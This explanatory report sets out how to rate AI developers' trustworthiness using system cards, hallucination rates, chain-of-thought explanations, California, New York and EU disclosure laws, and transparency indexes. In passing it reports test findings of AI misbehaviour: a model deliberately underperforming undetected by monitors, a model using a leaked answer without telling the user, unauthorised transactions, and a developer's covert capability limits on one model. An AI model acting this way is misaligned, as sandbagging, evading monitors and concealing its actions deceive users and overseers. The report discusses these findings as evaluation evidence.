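# Model cards, explanations and published hallucination rates as grounds for trusting AI developers

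## What developers disclose, and what a trust rating is for

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models publish documents about them. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and also covers the safeguards and the product around the model, though developers use the two names loosely. Some developers also report how often their models state falsehoods, and some show users an account of how a model reached its answer. Customers, regulators and researchers use this material when deciding how far to rely on a model or its developer, and a trust rating condenses that decision into a published or internal score. Anyone who makes or reads such a rating has to decide how much credit to give a developer for disclosing something at all, and how much to give only for what the disclosure shows and how well the evidence supports it.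 This problem is most serious with frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability.

### Language models and their falsehoods

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. It consists of a large network of simple computing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, store what the model has learned. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the developer first runs an enormous body of text and other material through the network while an algorithm automatically adjusts the weights after each mistake, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Finally, the developer combines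 the model with other components to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines GPT-5 and several other models with a chat interface, web access and filters.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

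Their account of why this happens begins with pretraining, and it holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and let the model sort the pile by treating any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is tied to the rate at which it missorts the pile:

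error rate ≥ 2 × missorting rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training text assign to the statements the model classifies as valid. Both corrections are small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to keep δ low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if one never appears in the training text, sorting true dates from false is close to a coin toss, and the bound on generated errors approaches 100 per cent. A related result for rare facts implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

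A model that always replied "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would be useless. Post-training could in principle teach a model to reply that way only when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the failure to do so. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their preferences also rewards plausible fabrication.

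Whether developers could ever eliminate hallucinations depends partly on the definition. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of them across all inputs. That proof counts any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues do not count as an error. A developer's statement that hallucination is inevitable therefore excuses less than it may appear to, because it leaves open how often a model should have declined to answer. The rate can still fall. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the release that accompanied the safety report in February 2026, described hallucinations as having become less common, though the report still listed them among the failures of leading systems.

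### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone with access to a model can ask it questions and count its mistakes, but most other facts about it have to come from the developer. These include what went into the training data, which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an information asymmetry, and notes that outsiders cannot solve it by building a copy because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information, such as intellectual property and security, but withholding it can also conceal unlicensed training data. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

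A model can give a neat explanation for a wrong answer. An explanation is any account of how a model came to its answer, and the most familiar kind is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The safety report illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and justified this line by line, remarking that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A system with one tried a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle, and correctly settled on the coffee bean. Its chain of thought was less neat than the sugar cube explanation, because it included a statement that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well" just before rejecting both.

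So a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer, or merely plausible. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out. The safety report describes their current techniques as unreliable and warns that they can mislead people who use them incorrectly. The developer's own engineers face the same difficulty, so their explanations do not deserve trust merely because they come from inside the company.

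### From two pages to three hundred

The model card dates from a time when most models did one job. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), nearly all of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They had in mind cases like that of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure hides this kind of failure, and the documentation of the time, where it existed, gave users little chance of spotting it before they deployed a model.

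Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked developers to break results down by group (such as age, sex or skin type), by combinations of groups, and by conditions of use (such as the equipment and surroundings). Their template has nine sections, covering the model's basic details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. One of their two sample cards describes a model that detects smiling faces in images, and the other a model that detects toxic comments. They did not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that describing the training data might be impossible in practice. But they still asked for minimal details, such as the distribution of the training data across the relevant groups and conditions, so a modern card with no information about training falls short of the original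 proposal.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, describe how these short records led to similar cards for datasets and then to today's comprehensive system cards. Cards have grown longer because a general-purpose model has no single task to test. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, counted 319 pages in the card for those models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, puts the card that followed in September 2026 at over 200. That later card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, describes one underlying model released in two forms, with extra safeguards on the general-use form that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Zhang and colleagues note that cards on community platforms, where small teams share their models, often lack the sections on evaluation and limitations, which are the ones a rater most needs.

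Developers also revise these documents after publication. Two days after the June release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the version 5 models already had a change log of corrections, including fixes to figures that had the wrong model name. OpenAI made a more substantial change six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A rater who scored the first version would not have seen that fuller warning.

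### Trust and trustworthiness

Long before system cards existed, the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that publishing more information was valuable in itself. In her Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she argued that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to its source and run some checks on it. She thought that openness destroys secrecy but may do nothing about deception, and that large amounts of information nobody can check add to uncertainty.

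This argument rests on a distinction between trust and trustworthiness, which a rating has to respect. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model or a developer. Trustworthiness is how far the model or developer deserves that reliance for a stated purpose, whatever people feel about it. In a talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said: "Trust is the response. Trustworthiness is what we have to judge." Surveys measure trust. In a British poll of 2007 that O'Neill cites in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, 90 per cent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 per cent said so of journalists. Such figures are easy to collect but don't help anyone choose a doctor. Professional investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents distrusted a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. Trustworthiness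 is much harder to measure. O'Neill's reason, which applies to companies as well as to people, is that the untrustworthy have to hide what they are.

Computer scientists Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction more formally in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They consider a model trustworthy only with respect to a "contract", an explicit statement of what users expect of it, such as correct answers on a certain kind of question or equal performance across races. A person trusts the model if they believe it will meet the contract and accept the risk that it may not. That trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Trust caused by a polished interface is unwarranted, because the user would trust the model just as much if someone secretly made it worse. This is true even though polished interfaces may often come with good models, since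 a rich company can pay for both. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, changing the model's real quality, and then measuring trust again.

The same test applies to a rating: whether the score would fall if the model got worse. The model would lose points awarded for a low error rate on a sound test, but keep those awarded for publishing a system card. A rating that measured how much people trust a model would fail this test. It would also reinforce itself, because people would rely on the model on the basis of a score that reflected their own reliance. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, likewise concludes that trust should rest on trustworthiness, so that users rely on a system neither too much nor too little.

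Publication can still be worth something. O'Neill allows that systems of accountability can give institutions a reason to behave well, and a developer that publishes a testable figure risks being proved wrong by outsiders. But she is scathing about what happens once a measure becomes a target. School league tables that count exam passes treat all subjects as equally hard, so schools pick easier exams. Similarly, a rating that awards a point per heading encourages developers to add headings, whether or not the text under them is useful.

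### Three things a rating can be about

A trustworthiness rating is ambiguous unless it specifies what is being rated. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates trust in an AI assistant from trust in its developer, and trust in competence from trust that the assistant or its makers have the right motives and commitments towards the user. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, observe that some readers of corporate disclosures care about the model, some about the whole system and some about the corporation. The useful division for ratings is between the developer's conduct, a particular model and a single answer.

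*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, from the sources of training data to usage policies. IBM got 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI got 14. These scores measure one part of a company's conduct, not how often its models answer correctly. A company that published poor test results would satisfy an indicator on disclosing them just as well as a company that published excellent ones, so xAI's low score is not evidence that its models make more mistakes than IBM's.

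Judging a single answer by the model's overall score is no safer. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 test questions right, and a user then asks it for the birthday of an obscure person who isn't in its training data. Without a search tool, it can only guess, and its chance of being right is about one in 365. The test score doesn't predict this because it is an average over questions that somebody else chose. An overall score can also understate a model's usefulness. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose mistakes follow a pattern that users can learn. A user who knows the pattern can reasonably rely on some of its answers.

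The product around the model also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warmer. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

The rater first collects the documents and matches them to the product that people use. The rater then scores the documents, using the existing indexes as a guide, and works out the numerator and denominator of each published hallucination rate before interpreting it. Next, the rater judges whether the explanations are faithful as well as plausible, and compares the developer's claims with evidence from outside the company. Before combining the results, the rater has to allow for the influence of disclosures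 on their readers, including raters.

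## Collecting the documents and matching them to the product

One system card is seldom enough to rate a model. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends) from "very low" to "low". The card leaves out much of the argument for this conclusion and refers the reader to a separate risk report from August 2026. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model to describe what has changed, and less often publishes a risk report covering all its models. The August report describes the models as they stood on 15 July, nearly seven weeks before the date on the Fable 5.1 card, so its argument is about older models.

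### The documents to collect

After the card and its change log, the most useful document is the developer's safety framework, a standing policy on which abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and the company rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under it. Anthropic has two, a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework that sets out how it meets its legal duties. Developers both set the thresholds and run the tests, so a rater should check which edition of a framework a card refers to. In a footnote to the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says it has revised a threshold for autonomous AI since version 2.2 of its scaling policy, and that it believes several past models would meet the new one.

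A behaviour specification describes how the developer wants its models to act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is Claude's constitution. Some test results are hard to interpret without it. One score in the 5.1 card measures how far the model's actions violate the constitution, and a reader who hasn't seen the constitution can't tell whether they would object to the same actions.

Summaries of training data are often separate from the model card. According to the CalMatters page on California's frontier AI bill, the state separately requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. Incident reports are also separate. The Astra card refers several times to a technical report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, after which OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. Companies also answer questions from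 outside researchers, such as those who compile transparency indexes, and these answers may include facts that no card contains.

Launch summaries are a poor substitute for these documents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, makes the same seven points that open the card, in nearly the same words. But in the current card, the point about alignment ends with a sentence on how the tests relate to training and on the limits that arise when a model recognises that it is being tested. The overview omits this sentence, so someone who reads only the overview sees the favourable claim about alignment without its qualification.

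### Two cards from September 2026

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, two days after the date on Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models. Both companies released their cards together with the models.

Anthropic's card gives an idea of what a modern model card contains. It has 49 pages on alignment, 40 on capabilities, 31 on the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's scaling policy, and 27 on model welfare, meaning the model's own possible interests. It has less than two pages on factual hallucinations and less than one on training data. OpenAI's card is a web page, so its length is harder to compare. It covers jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help), health advice, younger users, hallucinations, alignment and OpenAI's internal use of the model.

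Both cards give little information about training. OpenAI's has one sentence on the data, which mentions diverse datasets and filtering to reduce personal information. Anthropic's lists web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and describes how the company's web crawler behaves, but gives no amounts or proportions. Neither card gives even the minimal account of training data that Mitchell and colleagues asked for in 2018.

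The Chinese developer DeepSeek did almost the reverse with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Its technical report gave the model's size (671 billion parameters, or adjustable weights) and the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text), but had no section on safety testing. An engineer who wanted to reproduce the model would learn more from DeepSeek, while a hospital deciding whether to use one would learn more from OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither approach is more open overall.

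The two September cards also contain results that are unfavourable to their developers. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. Anthropic tested whether its models would admit to finding an answer left in the files of a coding task. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. A company has no obvious commercial reason to invent results like these, so they are more credible than the favourable ones, but they don't show that the company reported every unfavourable result it found.

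### What California requires

The law requires some of what a model card contains, and a rater needs to know which parts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a note from the law firm Cooley, describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers.

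The statute, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later modifications. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under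 its safety framework. It must publish the framework, review it at least once a year and publish a new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. A system card that includes the required items counts as a transparency report.

The law therefore requires only a small part of a 200-page card. If a large developer publishes a card with a section on catastrophic risk, that is evidence of little more than compliance. The tests of health advice, honesty and factual accuracy are voluntary, so including them is better evidence that the company is willing to expose itself to criticism. The company could also drop them from its next card without breaking this law.

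Developers give other information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months by default. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, although from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents. Developers may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A rater can treat an explained redaction more leniently than an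 unexplained gap.

The Act forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large ones from misleading people about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives the penalty for large frontier developers as up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on false statements but not to this penalty. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers had weakened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exemption and removing risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures.

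### The European Union and New York

The EU's AI Act covers more developers. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. That documentation includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, so the regulator can obtain facts that Anthropic has withheld from the public. Companies that build the model into their own products are entitled to separate information. Some openly released models have exemptions.

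For models with systemic risk, providers must also carry out evaluations and report serious incidents. They can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office a detailed report on each model, but has to publish a summary only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A rater therefore shouldn't mark down a European disclosure merely because the full report is confidential.

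Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also fine a provider for answering its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This protects the regulator from false statements, but doesn't directly help somebody reading a public model card.

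New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

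Like California, New York will require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The amended text from the New York State Senate puts an office within the Department of Financial Services in charge of implementing the law. Cooley lists incident response and ownership disclosure among the areas where New York goes beyond California. Since the two laws are otherwise so similar, a card written for SB 53 will probably meet most of New York's public requirements too.

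None of the three laws requires a developer to publish a hallucination rate. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. A chatbot that invents legal cases falls far short of this definition. SB 53's ban on false statements also does not cover a flattering hallucination rate, which is not a statement about catastrophic risk, although general consumer protection law might apply. A developer that puts a hallucination rate in a model card has chosen to publish it and has normally chosen the test too.

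### The threat of federal pre-emption

Several proposed federal laws would override the state requirements. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Such an order doesn't repeal a state law, because the Department still has to win in court.

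Congress could override SB 53 directly. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June 2026 House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Neither had become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 remained in force. Raters should record which law was in effect on the date of each document. If Congress did override SB 53, publishing a safety framework might become voluntary again in the United States, and a company that kept publishing one would deserve more credit than it does now.

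### Late and missing documents

The best-known delays come from 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in late August. Meta released Llama 4 in April with a model card but without a technical report like its long paper on Llama 3.

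These cases differ in seriousness. People who relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 in the first few weeks did so without the developer's test results, and the card came too late for decisions they had already made. Meta published some documentation for Llama 4, and outsiders could download the model and test it themselves. But they could not reconstruct its training from the download, so the missing report mattered most to people who wanted to know how Meta had made the model.

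Google's and OpenAI's explanations are weaker under SB 53. The law defines a frontier model by computing power, regardless of how important the developer considers the model. It counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company could still argue that a public preview is a kind of evaluation, but that would be hard to defend for a product people use in their daily work. For a rating, the relevant interval runs from the first day ordinary customers could use the model to the day the card appeared, whatever the company called the release.

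Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its system card together on 9 June 2026, and the card was the first that year to cause a scandal. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that readers of the card found within hours that the model would give worse answers than it could, without telling the user, when it detected a request connected with building frontier AI, such as help with the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". The company apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible.

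The card deserves some credit for opening the policy to challenge. Without it, users would have had little chance of discovering that some answers were deliberately weak, and Anthropic might not have changed course. But disclosing the policy doesn't make up for it. A rating that gave a point for "discloses safeguards" without assessing the safeguards themselves would have rewarded Anthropic on the day its users had most reason to complain.

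### Matching a card to the product

On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the card's section on safeguards to describe the new, visible version, so the original passage is no longer there. The change log records the replacement, and a section on model welfare keeps some of the context, but anyone who downloads the current card has to rely on press reports for the old wording, and those reports differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes a model that would "default to a less capable model". Goldman, who quotes the card, describes the same model answering with its effectiveness reduced. This matters to anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI research in its first days, since they may have measured a weakened model without knowing it. A dated copy of the original card would show which description is correct.

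Fable 5's other safeguards openly send some requests to a different model. Classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, flag topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 normally get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to an automatic fallback. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and customers can't turn it off. So the same question to "Fable 5" can produce an answer from Fable 5, an answer from Opus 4.8 or no answer.

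When the classifiers flag a question to Fable 5, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answers it. This makes little difference to most people, but it determines which model card some of them should read. Suppose Fable 5 gets 10 per cent of a customer's questions wrong and Opus 4.8 gets 20 per cent wrong. If the classifiers flag one question in 20, the overall error rate is 10.5 per cent. If they flag 60 per cent, as they might for a security company, the rate is 16 per cent, and the Opus 4.8 card would be the better guide to most of the answers. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

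In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, requests blocked over cybersecurity went to Opus 4.8, and those blocked over biology or AI research went to Opus 5. Anthropic found that these fallbacks made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the substitute models were less well aligned, though they were also less capable of giving harmful help.

Even without a fallback, the model in a test may not be the model in the product. Developers save copies, called snapshots, at different stages of training, and Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for some of its dangerous-capability tests. Safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers and standing instructions, may be on or off. The two September cards contain tests of many different configurations:

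| Test | Developer | What the developer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests | OpenAI | Astra without system-level safeguards |
| Conversations with under-18s | OpenAI | Astra with its protections for under-18s on |
| Deceiving users about coding work | OpenAI | Astra without the standard instructions in OpenAI's own products |
| Computer tasks at work | OpenAI | Astra with and without a policy on asking for confirmation |
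| Expert attempts to plan a biological attack | Anthropic | Mostly an earlier, helpful-only snapshot |
| Factual questions | Anthropic | The final snapshot of Mythos 5.1 |
| Audit of behaviour with fallbacks | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 with all its classifiers |

Testing a model without safeguards is useful because the better it behaves on its own, the less the safeguards have to catch. But the measured failure rate may be higher or lower than the one users experience. In OpenAI's workplace tests, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8 per cent of cases without the confirmation policy and 4.3 per cent with it. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate much more, from 38 per cent to 7.4 per cent. Astra's rate was therefore less than a fifth of its predecessor's without the policy, but more than half of it with the policy, which is the default for users. The comparison without the policy is the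 relevant one for customers who build their own product without it.

Scores from different cards are an even weaker basis for comparison. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, and that its graders, datasets and policies change over time. To measure improvement between two models, a rater should therefore use figures from the same card rather than subtract last year's number from this year's.

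Developers can also correct a score after a rater has recorded it. On 22 September, 19 days after release, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had configured the original runs wrongly. The card now gives a score of 64.7 on the version for clinicians, but neither the change log nor the section on health states the earlier figure. On the same day OpenAI added new results for Astra on updated alignment tests in an appendix, with a note in the main text. It had already removed one comparison chart on 9 September to reduce confusion. Later appendices cover GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra, so anyone looking for those products' safety documentation has to know to open the Astra card.

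On 25 June, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the executive summary of the Fable 5 card from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. For the 16 days before that, two raters could have correctly copied different risk levels from the same card. This is a reason to check any important claim against the detailed section behind it. Corrections alone shouldn't count against a developer, since one that never publishes any may not be looking for mistakes.

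### A collection checklist

1. Write down the exact product, including the model name, the app or programming interface, and any settings that affect safeguards.
2. Save a dated copy of the system card and its change log, and check for corrections again before publishing the rating.
3. Collect the safety framework, the latest risk report, the behaviour specification, the training-data summary, any incident reports and the company's answers to outside surveys. Note the edition or cut-off date of each.
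4. Record the dates on which customers first had access and on which the card appeared, with the developer's explanation for any gap.
5. Mark which disclosures the law required on that date and which were voluntary.
6. For every result that will affect the rating, note the snapshot, the safeguards in place and who ran the test.
7. Find out which requests go to another model, whether users can see this happen, and which card covers the substitute.
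8. List what is missing, separating redactions that the developer has explained from gaps that it has not.

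## Scoring the documents with existing indexes

To identify what a developer's documents leave out, a rater needs a list of what they should contain. Three published indexes provide such lists, but their ratings of xAI, which makes the Grok models, differ widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rates xAI's documentation as about 80 per cent complete. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, gives the company 14 points out of 100. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, gives it an F overall and a D for information sharing.

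### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

This index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data sources, computing power, energy and the pay of data workers. Thirty concern the model and its release, including tests of its abilities and risks. The other 36 concern how the model is used, including usage policies, the number of users and the reporting of incidents. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure.

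For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to each report on its flagship model as of May, and seven did. The researchers wrote the reports themselves for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using only what those companies had published. They also had an AI agent search the same sources. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found information the researchers had missed, and on eight it missed information they had found. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers checked everything it found.

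Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Next, they sent each company its scores, and the company could object, clarify or disclose more. This stage raised the average score by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort its staff put into the exchange, as the researchers acknowledge.

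The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 (40.69, rounded down). Most of the indicators changed in 2025, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed much less. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from earlier ones and added 55. Some became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague list of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

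The set of companies changed too. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, were new to the index and scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reports that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent. Some of the decline, however, reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores from the same edition are reasonable to compare, but a company's change between 2024 and 2025 needs checking indicator by indicator.

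The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a reader can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorized answers. Only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model.

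Each of these disclosures is worth one point, the same as publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did. A company can also earn a point, fairly, without giving readers the information in question. If it doesn't know how much energy its training used because it rented the computers, it gets the point for saying so and naming the supplier. Wan and colleagues also generally award the point when a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so clearly.

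No newer edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The current scores are for models that developers have since replaced, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's list of reports (2025).

### The AI Transparency Atlas

The Stanford index took its team a year. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models for less than $3 by automating the work. For each topic on their list, a program writes search queries and sends them to a commercial search service, which returns passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models read the passages separately and label the topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The program uses the majority label for each topic and combines the results using fixed weights.

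| Section | Points |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 |
| Critical risk (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety, privacy) | 20 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Training data | 15 |
| Intended use | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 |

The paper is unclear about what the program scored. Its text refers to 23 subsections, but its table of weights lists 36. The table's points add up to 100, so another rater could reuse it, but they couldn't be sure that the published scores came from it. The paper also doesn't state how many points a topic gets if it is only "mentioned", or what happens if the three language models assign three different labels.

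A more serious weakness is that Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between the labels and human judgement. Three language models can all make the same mistake, especially when they read the same search results. The Stanford researchers' agent returned irrelevant material, which suggests such mistakes would be common enough to matter. At these prices, a rater could afford to check by hand every label that affects a decision.

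### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its index covers the safety practices of nine companies. Disclosure is only one part of the index, which has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

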